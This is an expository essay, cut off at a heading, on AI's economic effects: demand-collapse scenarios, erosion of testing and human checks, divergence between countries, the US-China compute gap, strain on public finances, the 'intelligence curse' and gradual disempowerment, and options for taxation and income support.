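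Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by changing how firms pay for labour and AI. In their model, a team of specialists is a fixed cost, while AI charges vary with the amount of work. A firm with a team keeps more of each pound of sales, so the team pays for itself only when sales are high enough. For example, a team might cost an extra £150,000 a year and let the firm keep an extra 20p of each pound. If every local firm keeps its team, the staff's spending might hold each firm's sales at £900,000, making a team worth £180,000. If every firm automates, sales might drop to £600,000, and a team would be worth only £120,000. Either situation can last, and firms' expectations help decide which one occurs.

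A permanent tax is then unnecessary. Automated firms could pay firms that keep their teams, and stop once enough teams had returned. But the argument concerns a region whose AI fees go to a developer elsewhere. It is weaker for a whole country with its own AI developers, because some of the money comes back into that country's economy.

### The Citrini scenario

Investors had already seen a more dramatic version of this loop in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028 that the investment research firm Citrini Research published on 22 February 2026. Its writers call it a scenario, not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that the memo may have helped cause that week's fall in share prices.

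In the story, firms lay off office workers in 2026 and spend much of the savings on AI. Profits and share prices rise at first. Then the former office workers, who had done much of the country's discretionary spending, cut back. Firms that sell to them lose revenue and respond by replacing more staff with AI. By the second quarter of 2027 the United States is in recession. Software companies default on their loans, and lenders begin to doubt that people who had good jobs when they borrowed can repay their mortgages. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 per cent, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 per cent from its peak, and the labour share has dropped from 56 to 46 per cent in four years. The memo uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in national accounts but never circulates through the economy.

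One example in the memo shows where the argument can be challenged. A company cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million its workers lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the rest becomes higher profits or lower prices. Total spending falls only if the people who receive this money spend less of it than the workers did, and nobody borrows the difference to invest.

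### The economists' replies

Economists replied within days. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* objected that the memo had no explicit model, so readers could not tell why the economy was supposed to crash. Others argued that the missing $30 million would return as spending.

Part of it could return through cheaper goods. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that AI's owners cannot earn billions from a flood of new products unless prices are low enough for most people to buy them. How much this helps workers depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI competes with people for vacancies. In the simulation, AI adds almost nothing to unemployment if customers buy much more as prices fall, but adds 7.2 percentage points if they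 buy only a little more. AI does about a third of the work in both cases.

Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), from a firm that trades shares and bonds, argues on accounting grounds that output cannot boom while demand collapses, because if measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. That rules out Ghost GDP as a lasting state, but a slump is still possible. If firms expect few buyers, they can leave machines idle, and then output and demand fall together.

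Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works out when that would happen. In his example, output starts at 100, workers spend 90 per cent of any extra income and owners spend 20 per cent. With a labour share of 60 per cent, people on average spend 62 per cent of extra income. Some spending, 38 to begin with, doesn't depend on income, and output is this amount divided by the fraction of extra income that people save:

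38/(1 − 0.62) = 100.

AI then cuts the labour share to 5 per cent, so people spend only 23.5 per cent of extra income. Cheaper goods raise the fixed spending to just 40, because owners already have most of what they want, and output falls to

40/(1 − 0.235) ≈ 52.

The example assumes that nobody invests the extra savings. When Imas adds investment to the example, he finds that it would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to over 50 per cent to prevent a slump. He still thinks a fall in output is unlikely, because people keep finding new things to want, owners can invest in supplying them, and governments would act before things got that bad. But he expects weak demand to hold back growth.

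How much the owners of capital spend therefore matters more than the accounting. Citadel Securities points out that these owners can spend their profits, invest them or pay tax on them, and it puts AI investment at about 2 per cent of American GDP in early 2026. That investment supports demand now, but it is far too small to absorb savings on the scale in Imas's example.

The dispute over monetary policy is partly about its purpose. Citrini Research argues that interest-rate cuts could calm financial markets but would not stop AI from doing a $180,000 manager's job for $200 a month. Marginal Revolution replies that people would still find ways to invest new money from the US Federal Reserve, including in AI. Both could be right, because a central bank can support total spending without restoring the value of a manager's skills. Rate cuts would fail to support spending only if rates reached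 their lower limit while firms still saw little worth investing in, which is hard to reconcile with a boom in data centres.

Governments could also replace lost wages directly. Citadel Securities expects democracies to do so, but in the memo, politicians argue until it is nearly too late. Predicting how quickly governments would act takes political judgement, and economic models are little help.

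Citadel Securities concludes that a lasting slump would require much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response, very little new investment and no limit on computing power. This is a strong argument about 2028, but a weaker one about AI that outperforms people at all cognitive work, because much of the replacement is already part of that premise. The outcome would then depend mainly on investment and government policy. Low unemployment in late 2026 doesn't refute the memo either, since its headline figures also show little trouble until 2027, but a healthy American economy in the summer of 2027 would refute it.

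### Testing and human checks

Competition also affects how carefully firms use AI. In the tax-return example, a year's lead is worth up to £440,000, so three more months of testing could cost the first adopter £110,000. If the tests had a 5 per cent chance of preventing a fault that would cost the firm £1 million, they would be worth only £50,000 to the firm, so it would skip them. If the fault would also cost clients £3 million that the firm never had to repay, the tests would be worth £200,000 to the firm and its clients combined.

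Human checks are vulnerable for the same reason. The insurer described earlier would drop its £10 check once the AI erred in fewer than one claim in 160. If each mistake costs the customer another £2,000, the check is worth keeping for the insurer and customer combined until errors fall below one in 320. At one error in 200, an insurer that drops the check saves an average of £2 per claim and costs its customers £8. A rival that keeps its checkers has to charge more or accept a lower profit.

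Better AI can make human checks less effective. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 paper by Bastani and Cachon which shows that, as AI becomes more reliable, paying people enough to oversee it properly becomes prohibitively expensive. Someone who reviews 50 claims a day will see a mistake most days if the AI errs once in 20 claims, but only about once in 200 working days if it errs once in 10,000. The employer then has little way to tell a careful checker from one who approves everything. This matters most where a rare mistake could be disastrous, as in running a power grid.

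Some customers will pay more for careful work. In Banerjee and Wang's model, firms that keep specialists can charge more, partly because the specialists check the work and take responsibility for it. The higher price gives firms a reason to keep checks where buyers can judge quality, as a company hiring a law firm often can. Someone buying a £73 tax return usually can't tell whether a person has read it. Making firms pay for the harm their AI does to customers would give them a reason to keep the checks that are worth their cost. Requiring every firm to test for three months would also remove most of the £110,000 penalty for being careful, because no rival could use the time to get ahead.

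## How far leading countries pull ahead of the rest

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 15 per cent a year while the other grows by 2 per cent. The higher rate is roughly what Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches by 2030. The first economy is 1.8 times as large as the second after five years, 3.3 times after ten and 11 times after twenty. This calculation is not a forecast, since it holds the scenario's growth rate constant for two decades and assumes that the second country gains nothing extra from AI.

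A country that starts late falls less far behind than one that keeps growing more slowly. If the second country also began to grow by 15 per cent a year after five years, the leader's economy would stay 1.8 times as large.

### The divergence after industrialisation

Average income in Western countries, including Japan, rose from 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, according to *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017). A difference in growth of about three-quarters of a percentage point a year was enough to widen the gap this much over 180 years. If leading countries grew by 15 per cent a year and the rest by 2 per cent, the ratio would increase by the same factor in about eleven years.

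Comin and Mestieri studied the spread of 25 technologies across 139 countries. For each country, they measured the adoption lag (the years between a technology's invention and its arrival) and the intensity of use (how much the country used the technology once it arrived, adjusted for income). The average lag fell from 130 years for mechanised spindles to 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet, and it fell faster outside the West. But the gap in intensity widened. They estimate from a trend line that non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55 per cent as intensively as Western ones, compared with only about 24 per cent for a technology invented in 1983.

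When Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a growth model, they reproduced about three-quarters of the actual widening of the income gap between rich and poor countries. The late arrival of technologies explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth. They do not try to explain why poorer countries used new technologies less, so their work cannot show whether AI will repeat the pattern, but it does show that early access is a poor guide to who benefits. A country where office workers chat with an AI system has adopted AI, but it may use a tiny fraction of the AI labour used in a country whose firms run millions of copies.

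### How the gap could widen

The income from AI goes first to whoever owns the models and the computers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

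Other countries pay these owners for access. Suppose a Kenyan bank replaces clerks who cost £1 million a year with an American AI service that costs £300,000. The bank gains £700,000 and the clerks lose £1 million, so Kenya is £300,000 worse off unless the clerks find other work. If their new jobs pay more than £300,000 in total, Kenya gains overall. The cheaper the AI service, the less the clerks need to earn for that to happen. The research organisation Forethought argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a single American developer could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains from trade. If several developers competed, most of the gains might go to the foreign firms that supply the factories and workers.

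India is more exposed because it exports cognitive work, including software, accounting and customer support. Suppose a British insurer pays an Indian company £2 million a year to handle claims. If the insurer switches to AI that does the work for £500,000, it saves £1.5 million a year and India loses £2 million of foreign earnings, which it needs to pay for imports such as oil. If many clients did the same, the rupee would probably fall, making imports more expensive but helping Indian factories to sell abroad. Indian companies could use AI themselves and charge less, but clients might still buy the AI directly unless they wanted a supplier that knew their systems and accepted liability for mistakes.

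Call centres and factories have helped many poor countries to develop. In *The Next Great Divergence*, a presentation for the United Nations Development Programme, Schellekens (2025) warns that automation threatens both. Rich countries can pay to retrain displaced workers, while countries such as Viet Nam and the Philippines have less money to help theirs.

The threat to factory jobs in poor countries depends on robots. Low wages draw manufacturers there, but a company with cheap enough robots could build near its customers instead. A 2022 study by Alonso and co-authors found that better robots could reduce output in developing countries, especially by replacing unskilled workers. AI that outperforms people only at cognitive work might have the opposite effect. In the earlier worked example, pay for physical work rose more than sevenfold because it had become the scarce input, and poor countries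 have many manual workers. These workers would gain mainly by making goods for export or by migrating, since work such as roofing has to be done on site.

### What helps other countries catch up

A country can use a frontier model without building one. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, puts the American share of ChatGPT traffic at only 19 per cent. Middle-income countries accounted for half of global generative AI use in 2024, but low-income countries for less than 1 per cent, partly because many people there lack electricity.

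Cheap AI could be worth most where experts are scarce. Schellekens gives the example of automated tests that screen for disease without a specialist. He also reports that fewer than one in five rural residents of Asia and the Pacific can use basic spreadsheet functions. People without those skills could talk to an AI system instead, much as many countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones, but they would still need power, a network and a device.

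Copying a method is usually cheaper than discovering it. Forethought cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied American training methods and improved on them. Even an announcement can help rivals. When OpenAI published a graph showing that its o1 model did better with more computing time per question, other developers learned which approach to try. The Council of Economic Advisers quotes a 2025 estimate by Microsoft that seven countries had a model among the world's best 200, and that the furthest behind, Israel, trailed the frontier by 11 months.

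Trade also spreads the gains. AI systems can design robots, but building them takes factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Forethought therefore expects most manufacturing to take place abroad even if America has a large lead in AI.

Owners of energy and minerals can charge more as demand rises. The Council cites an International Energy Agency estimate that by 2030 data centres alone could need over 10 per cent of today's world supply of gallium, a metal used in chips. According to *In the AI race with the US* (Yew and Wen, 2026), China's rapid construction of power stations could help it narrow the gap with the United States. But a country with neither minerals nor spare electricity gains nothing this way, and where a few people own a mine, the rest of the population may see little of the income.

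### What current estimates cover

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, provides the most detailed estimates. It scales each country's productivity gain by how many of its jobs AI can affect, how well its infrastructure, skills and laws suit AI, and whether it can obtain the necessary chips and data. AI can strongly affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 26 per cent in low-income countries. The model then calculates how much higher GDP would be after ten years with AI than without it.

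| Economy | Low productivity case | High productivity case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

In the high case, the American gain is twice that of low-income countries, but over a decade this widens the ratio between their outputs by only 2.6 per cent. If restrictions on chips and data halved the productivity gains of poorer countries other than China, the American gain would be more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation in poorer countries narrows the gap but does not close it.

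The model treats jobs that AI can affect as a source of productivity and leaves out unemployment. A country with many call centres therefore looks likely to benefit, although it might lose much of its export income. This makes the estimates least reliable for countries like India and the Philippines.

Other researchers also expect rich countries to gain more at first. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, from the Bank for International Settlements, attributes this to their skilled workforces, digital networks and concentration in knowledge-based industries. *L’IA et les divergences mondiales de productivité* adds that young workforces and knowledge from abroad could help poorer countries, but that structural weaknesses may outweigh both.

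AI could speed up growth in poorer regions and still widen the gaps between countries there. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) suggests that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. But Singapore, South Korea and China are investing heavily in AI, while some of their neighbours are still working on basic internet access.

The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence, the first being the period when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest. It ranks the United States ahead of China and the European Union on most measures of investment, performance and adoption. The estimates it collects of AI's effect on GDP range from about 1 to 45 per cent, and nearly all assume that AI can replace only part of human labour. The Council says little about AI that could do every human task,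 which the IMF model also leaves out.

### Whether one country could outgrow the world

Forethought does consider such AI, and adds robots that can do all physical work. An economy could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that output after *t* years is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*),

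where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is output at the start and *k* is a constant. Take two economies that do not trade, with outputs of 60 and 40, and set *k* at 0.001. They begin by growing at 6 and 4 per cent a year. After ten years their outputs are 150 and 67, and after sixteen they are 1,500 and 111. The larger economy's share of the total has risen from 60 to 93 per cent without any conquest. If both had grown at the same constant rate, its share would still be 60 per cent. Like the earlier models of explosive growth, this one soon reaches infinity, so it can hold only for a time.

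Trade is the first obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all other countries traded freely with one another, they would form a bloc with 75 per cent of output and outgrow America. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Forethought considers this plausible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

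No country can make advanced chips alone, so losing trade would hurt even the leader. Forethought replies that if an end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and very fast growth would soon make up the loss. But Forethought assumes that every country would lose the same share of its output. A leader that depended on foreign chipmaking machines could lose a far larger share than a country that mainly exported food.

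Forethought takes the spread of technology more seriously. American AI companies would compete to sell abroad, and buyers could take a robot apart to see how it worked. To prevent this spread, the government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems replaced the staff who know a laboratory's secrets. This might protect an unreleased model, but not the designs that foreign factories would need to build the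 product.

Members of a winning bloc might also fear that part of their own bloc would later outgrow them. If 51 of 100 equal economies outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

The argument depends on accelerating growth, which most economists do not expect, and it deliberately leaves out war. If growth did accelerate, a leader might make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company with $1 trillion of machinery would have to double it every month for nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns.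 Forethought thinks this probably would not happen soon after AI matched people at all work.

### The gap in computing power between the United States and China

For now, the United States has far more computing power than China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It finds that the site has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, and projects 141,000 by early 2028.

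China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips, largely because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips and of the equipment to make them. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall from just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's to about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

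Chinese companies can use more computing power than these figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, around a third of the country's total, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

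These routes may be closing. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to block smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation (training a model on another model's answers), according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result. Looser controls would narrow the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

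China also restricts some technology exports. In 2020, it revised its export-control catalogue to require a licence for exporting algorithms that recommend personalised content. Even if China tightened its controls, developing countries could keep using the Chinese models they had already downloaded.

### How fear of a rival weakens caution

A small lead leaves little time for safety tests. If a new system needs three months of testing, a country nine months ahead would still be six months ahead afterwards, but a country two months ahead would fall a month behind. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is close has the same reason to skip the tests. The trailing country may also skip them in the hope of catching up. Countries, like firms, also have too little reason to test for faults that would mostly harm others.

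American policy already links the race to deregulation. The Council of Economic Advisers calls deregulation part of the groundwork for "American AI dominance" and quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the AI race, but it is mainly concerned with the cost of building data centres. This is good evidence that officials use the race to justify faster construction, but much weaker evidence that the race has reduced safety testing.

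Chip controls could make the leading country more careful or less. A longer lead gives it more time to test its systems, but the controls may also convince the other side that the leader wants to hold it back, which makes any agreement to slow down harder to reach. A government can require all its own companies to test their systems for three months, but it needs an agreement to get another state to do the same, and that agreement would need some way to detect cheating. Cottier and Bye's satellite images suggest that each side could estimate the size of the other's largest data centres, but could not tell what the computers inside were doing.

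## How public finances and political institutions come under strain

A government that wants its country to lead in AI may also depend on taxing the wages that AI replaces. Rich countries generally tax wages more heavily than income from capital, so when income moves from workers to owners of capital, the same GDP yields less tax. Some writers also fear that a state which no longer needs its citizens' work may have less reason to look after them.

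### How much American tax rests on wages

The US federal government collected revenue equal to 17.3 per cent of GDP in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025).

| Source | $ billion | Share of receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,656 | 51% |
| Payroll taxes | 1,748 | 33% |
| Corporate income taxes | 452 | 9% |
| Customs duties | 195 | 4% |
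| Other | 183 | 3% |
| Total | 5,235 | 100% |

Individual income tax also falls on dividends, rent and capital gains. A better guide to the role of wages is the tax that employers withhold from pay, which made up 69 per cent of receipts in the first eight months of fiscal 2026, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026). That is about 12 per cent of GDP. With a labour share of 60 per cent, it amounts to a tax rate of 20 per cent on labour income. Corporate tax and the rest of individual income tax raise about 4 per cent of GDP from the 40 per cent that goes to capital, a rate of 10 per cent. Federal revenue as a share of GDP is then roughly

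0.20*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*) + 0.013,

where *s* is the labour share and the last term covers customs duties and other receipts.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the labour share is 45 per cent and GDP is 32 per cent larger than without AI. The table separates these two effects and gives every figure as a percentage of the original GDP.

| Revenue from | Labour share 60% | Labour share 45%, same GDP | Labour share 45%, GDP 32% larger |
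|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 12.0 | 9.0 | 11.9 |
| Capital | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Other sources | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Total | 17.3 | 15.8 | 20.9 |

The fall in the labour share alone costs the government 1.5 per cent of GDP, or about $450 billion a year in an economy the size of America's in 2025. But with the extra growth, revenue is 21 per cent higher than without AI. The estimate is rough, partly because it ignores that some withheld tax is refunded to workers and counts some self-employed people's earnings as capital income. It also assumes that owners keep paying 10 per cent in tax however large their profits become. On that assumption, federal taxes would still raise 11.3 per cent of GDP even if the labour share fell to zero.

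Whether the budget improves therefore depends mostly on spending, which was 23.1 per cent of GDP in 2025. If spending grew in line with the economy, the deficit would rise from 5.9 to 7.4 per cent of GDP. If the government held spending at what it would have been without AI, the deficit would fall below 2 per cent. But restoring cognitive workers' income through transfers in the extreme scenario would cost about 9 per cent of GDP, more than three times the extra revenue.

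Governments would find it hard to hold spending down. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where governments take 37.0 per cent of labour income and 19.6 per cent of capital income. In its main scenario, the share of tasks that machines do rises by 5 percentage points in private firms and by 2.5 in public services. Output grows by 12 per cent, but the deficit also rises by nearly 1 per cent of output, almost entirely because income moves from labour to capital, which is taxed less. Public services would have to shrink as a share of the economy to make up for the lost revenue, but they don't, because people want more health care and education as they get richer. Public services could grow by 7.3 per cent without widening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 per cent. If governments froze services in real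 terms, the deficit would fall by 1.5 per cent of output. Even that might not be enough for a country whose new machines belong to foreigners, who would spend their income, and might pay their taxes, elsewhere.

The think tank ITIF disagrees that the tax base is in danger. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), it argues that only a large and lasting fall in the labour share would erode the tax base, and that displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labour market for good. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the fall as certain, but people can find new jobs while their share of income shrinks. In the extreme scenario, 88 per cent of the labour force is still in work.

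The United States would start from a weak fiscal position. It ran a deficit of $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026 and spent $1.36 trillion, a quarter of its receipts, on debt service, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

### Benefits tied to jobs

In the extreme scenario, about 14 million more Americans are unemployed than without AI. If each of them drew $20,000 in benefits a year, the total would be $280 billion a year. Unemployment insurance could cost much less, because most states stop paying after about six months and require a recent work record. Graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* warns that many of those affected would leave the workforce or never enter it, so neither the unemployment rate nor the cost of benefits would show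 the full damage.

Pensions come under pressure on both revenue and spending. Payroll taxes, which mostly pay for older people's pensions and health care, raised 5.8 per cent of GDP in 2025 and would raise about 4.3 per cent if the labour share fell to 45 per cent. In the extreme scenario, they would still raise about as many dollars as without AI, because total pay hardly changes. But people who lose their jobs in their early sixties may claim their pensions sooner, drawing benefits in years when they would otherwise have paid payroll taxes.

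Job losses would also raise public spending on health cover, mainly in the United States. Many American workers have insurance through an employer, and those who lose it may turn to subsidised private plans or to Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Medicaid cost the federal government $668 billion in 2025. In Britain, a laid-off accountant keeps the same health care but pays much less of the tax that funds it.

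### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their leaders' hold on power. Suppose a child's education costs the state $150,000 and raises her lifetime pay by $1 million. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, the state collects $200,000, which is $50,000 more than it spent. If AI does her job instead, the state loses the $150,000. Drago and Laine argue that the state would then lose its financial reason to fund schools, even though many parents would still want human teachers.

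Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler whose income comes from oil needs wells, roads and a port, but not an educated population. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it keeps improving, cannot run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil state still needs.

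The warning sign they propose is a government that relies on AI companies for revenue the way oil states rely on oil. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. In the calculation above, capital's share of US federal revenue rises from 23 to 35 per cent in the extreme scenario. The full curse would therefore require far more automation than Korinek and colleagues consider.

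Some of the evidence for the analogy is weak. Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where most people are extremely poor despite $24 trillion of untapped minerals. But untapped minerals bring a government no income, and the country's long history of war could explain much of its poverty.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument beyond public revenue. It contends that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people to run them, and that dependence weakens as AI takes over more of the work.

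- In the economy, firms need workers and customers. If AI companies mostly trade with one another, wages and household spending have less influence on what the economy produces.
- A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. A government with automated offices and police has less to fear from a strike or a mutiny.
- Culture spreads through people, who tend to drop ideas that harm them. AI systems could write and circulate most of what people read, and select it for attention or profit.

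When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. Companies with large AI profits can pay for lobbying and media, which may win them laws that favour more automation. Anyone who holds back from automating risks losing to a competitor. Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar account by Critch and Russell, in which automated industries eventually sustain an economy without people. In Drago and Laine's account, a few owners and officials could stay in charge, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account even they might lose control, because a minister who cannot follow an AI adviser's reasoning can do little but approve its advice.

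*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts, pointing out that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. That assumption may not hold, because advanced chips depend on long supply chains, stable finance and reliable courts, and a society in serious disorder might be unable to keep improving its AI. This objection is stronger against accounts of violent collapse than against accounts of a slow loss of influence in a country that stays rich and orderly.

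### Votes, courts and well-run oil states

Democracies already support many people who do no paid work. Social Security and Medicare made up 37 per cent of American federal spending in 2025, and most of the people they support have retired. Politicians protect these programmes because pensioners vote. But pensioners are an imperfect comparison, because most earned their claim by working, and their working children also gain when the state supports them.

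Courts can also make a government act against its financial interest. In 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and the Treasury refunded $145 billion. Drago and Laine's argument about revenue cannot explain the refunds, but they happened in a country where officials still expect to obey judges.

Oil money alone doesn't decide how a country treats its people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both autocracies that earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers' policies reflect the threats they see to their hold on power. If AI can guard a ruler against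 revolt, that ruler may have less reason to treat people well.

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handles oil well, but oil provides only about 30 per cent of its government's revenue, so the state still needs its workers. Its experience shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but leaves open whether they could survive if the state needed nobody's labour. The main disagreement is therefore about whether voters could still remove a government that had automated its police, army and administration, which no country has tested. The arguments for the curse give good reasons to expect weaker incentives, but much less reason to think that existing democracies must fail.

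### Taxing AI and its owners

The most direct response to a shrinking tax base is to tax something other than wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, favour consumption taxes while people still do most of the consuming. If an owner earns $1 million from AI and spends $400,000 of it, a 20 per cent consumption tax collects $80,000, while a tax on wages collects nothing. The consumption tax doesn't reach the other $600,000 until someone spends it, so wealth can still become concentrated. Consumption taxes are the best-tested option because many countries already collect value-added tax, but they also raise prices for people who have lost their jobs.

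Taxes on computing power or robots discourage firms from building them. Korinek and Lockwood would rather tax the tokens that AI models produce, and only when consumers buy the service, so that the tax doesn't distort how businesses operate. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also backs token taxes and proposes a three-stage audit to enforce them. Critics cited in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) object that such taxes are hard to define and administer.

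Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing the electricity that data centres use, which would be easier to measure, but the tax might raise little. If American data centres used 400 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise $20 billion, less than a twentieth of the $450 billion gap. A much higher rate would encourage companies to build abroad.

Governments could also tax rents, meaning profits above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile. In theory, such a tax doesn't reduce investment, but officials struggle to tell a rent from a reward for taking risks. Jackson and Kanik find that when one company has a monopoly over AI, a tax on its profits cannot at first compensate the workers AI displaces, because their losses grow faster than its profits. The government would also need to tax the engineers and others whose pay AI raises, until the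 company's profits grow large enough to cover the whole cost.

In the longer term, AI systems might use a growing share of output for their own purposes, which a tax on human consumption would miss. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a forest, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 per cent. With different assumptions about preferences and a 20 per cent return, the best tax is about 11 per cent.

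### Supporting people directly

Revenue helps displaced workers only if the government spends it on them. The costs below are illustrations based on the job losses in the extreme scenario.

| Measure | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | $12,000 for each of 270 million adults | $3.2 trillion |
| Wage insurance | $10,000 for each of 8 million people who changed occupation | $80 billion |
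| Job guarantee | $40,000 for each of 14 million jobs | $560 billion |

A basic income reaches everyone, including carers and graduates who have never had a job, but it would cost about 60 per cent of current federal receipts. In an American trial that Eva Vivalt and co-authors reported in 2024, people who received $1,000 a month for three years worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group. That effect is small, but a trial with 1,000 recipients cannot show how paying everyone would affect prices and taxes.

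Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a worse-paid job. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied an American scheme for older workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, and found that it got people back to work sooner and paid for itself. Wage insurance would suit the early years of automation, but it does nothing for people who cannot find a job at any wage.

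A job guarantee would give those people work as well as income. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that a guarantee in one Austrian town improved participants' finances, social contact and sense of purpose. But if AI did all cognitive work better than people, useful guaranteed jobs would mostly involve physical work or personal contact, and a former lawyer might be bad at them.

Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) found that in June 2026, 39.9 per cent of American adults wanted to tax AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for everyone, and only 8.7 per cent wanted policymakers to do nothing. The survey listed ideas without their costs, so support might be lower for a dividend that also raised the price of AI services.

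### A publicly run AI provider

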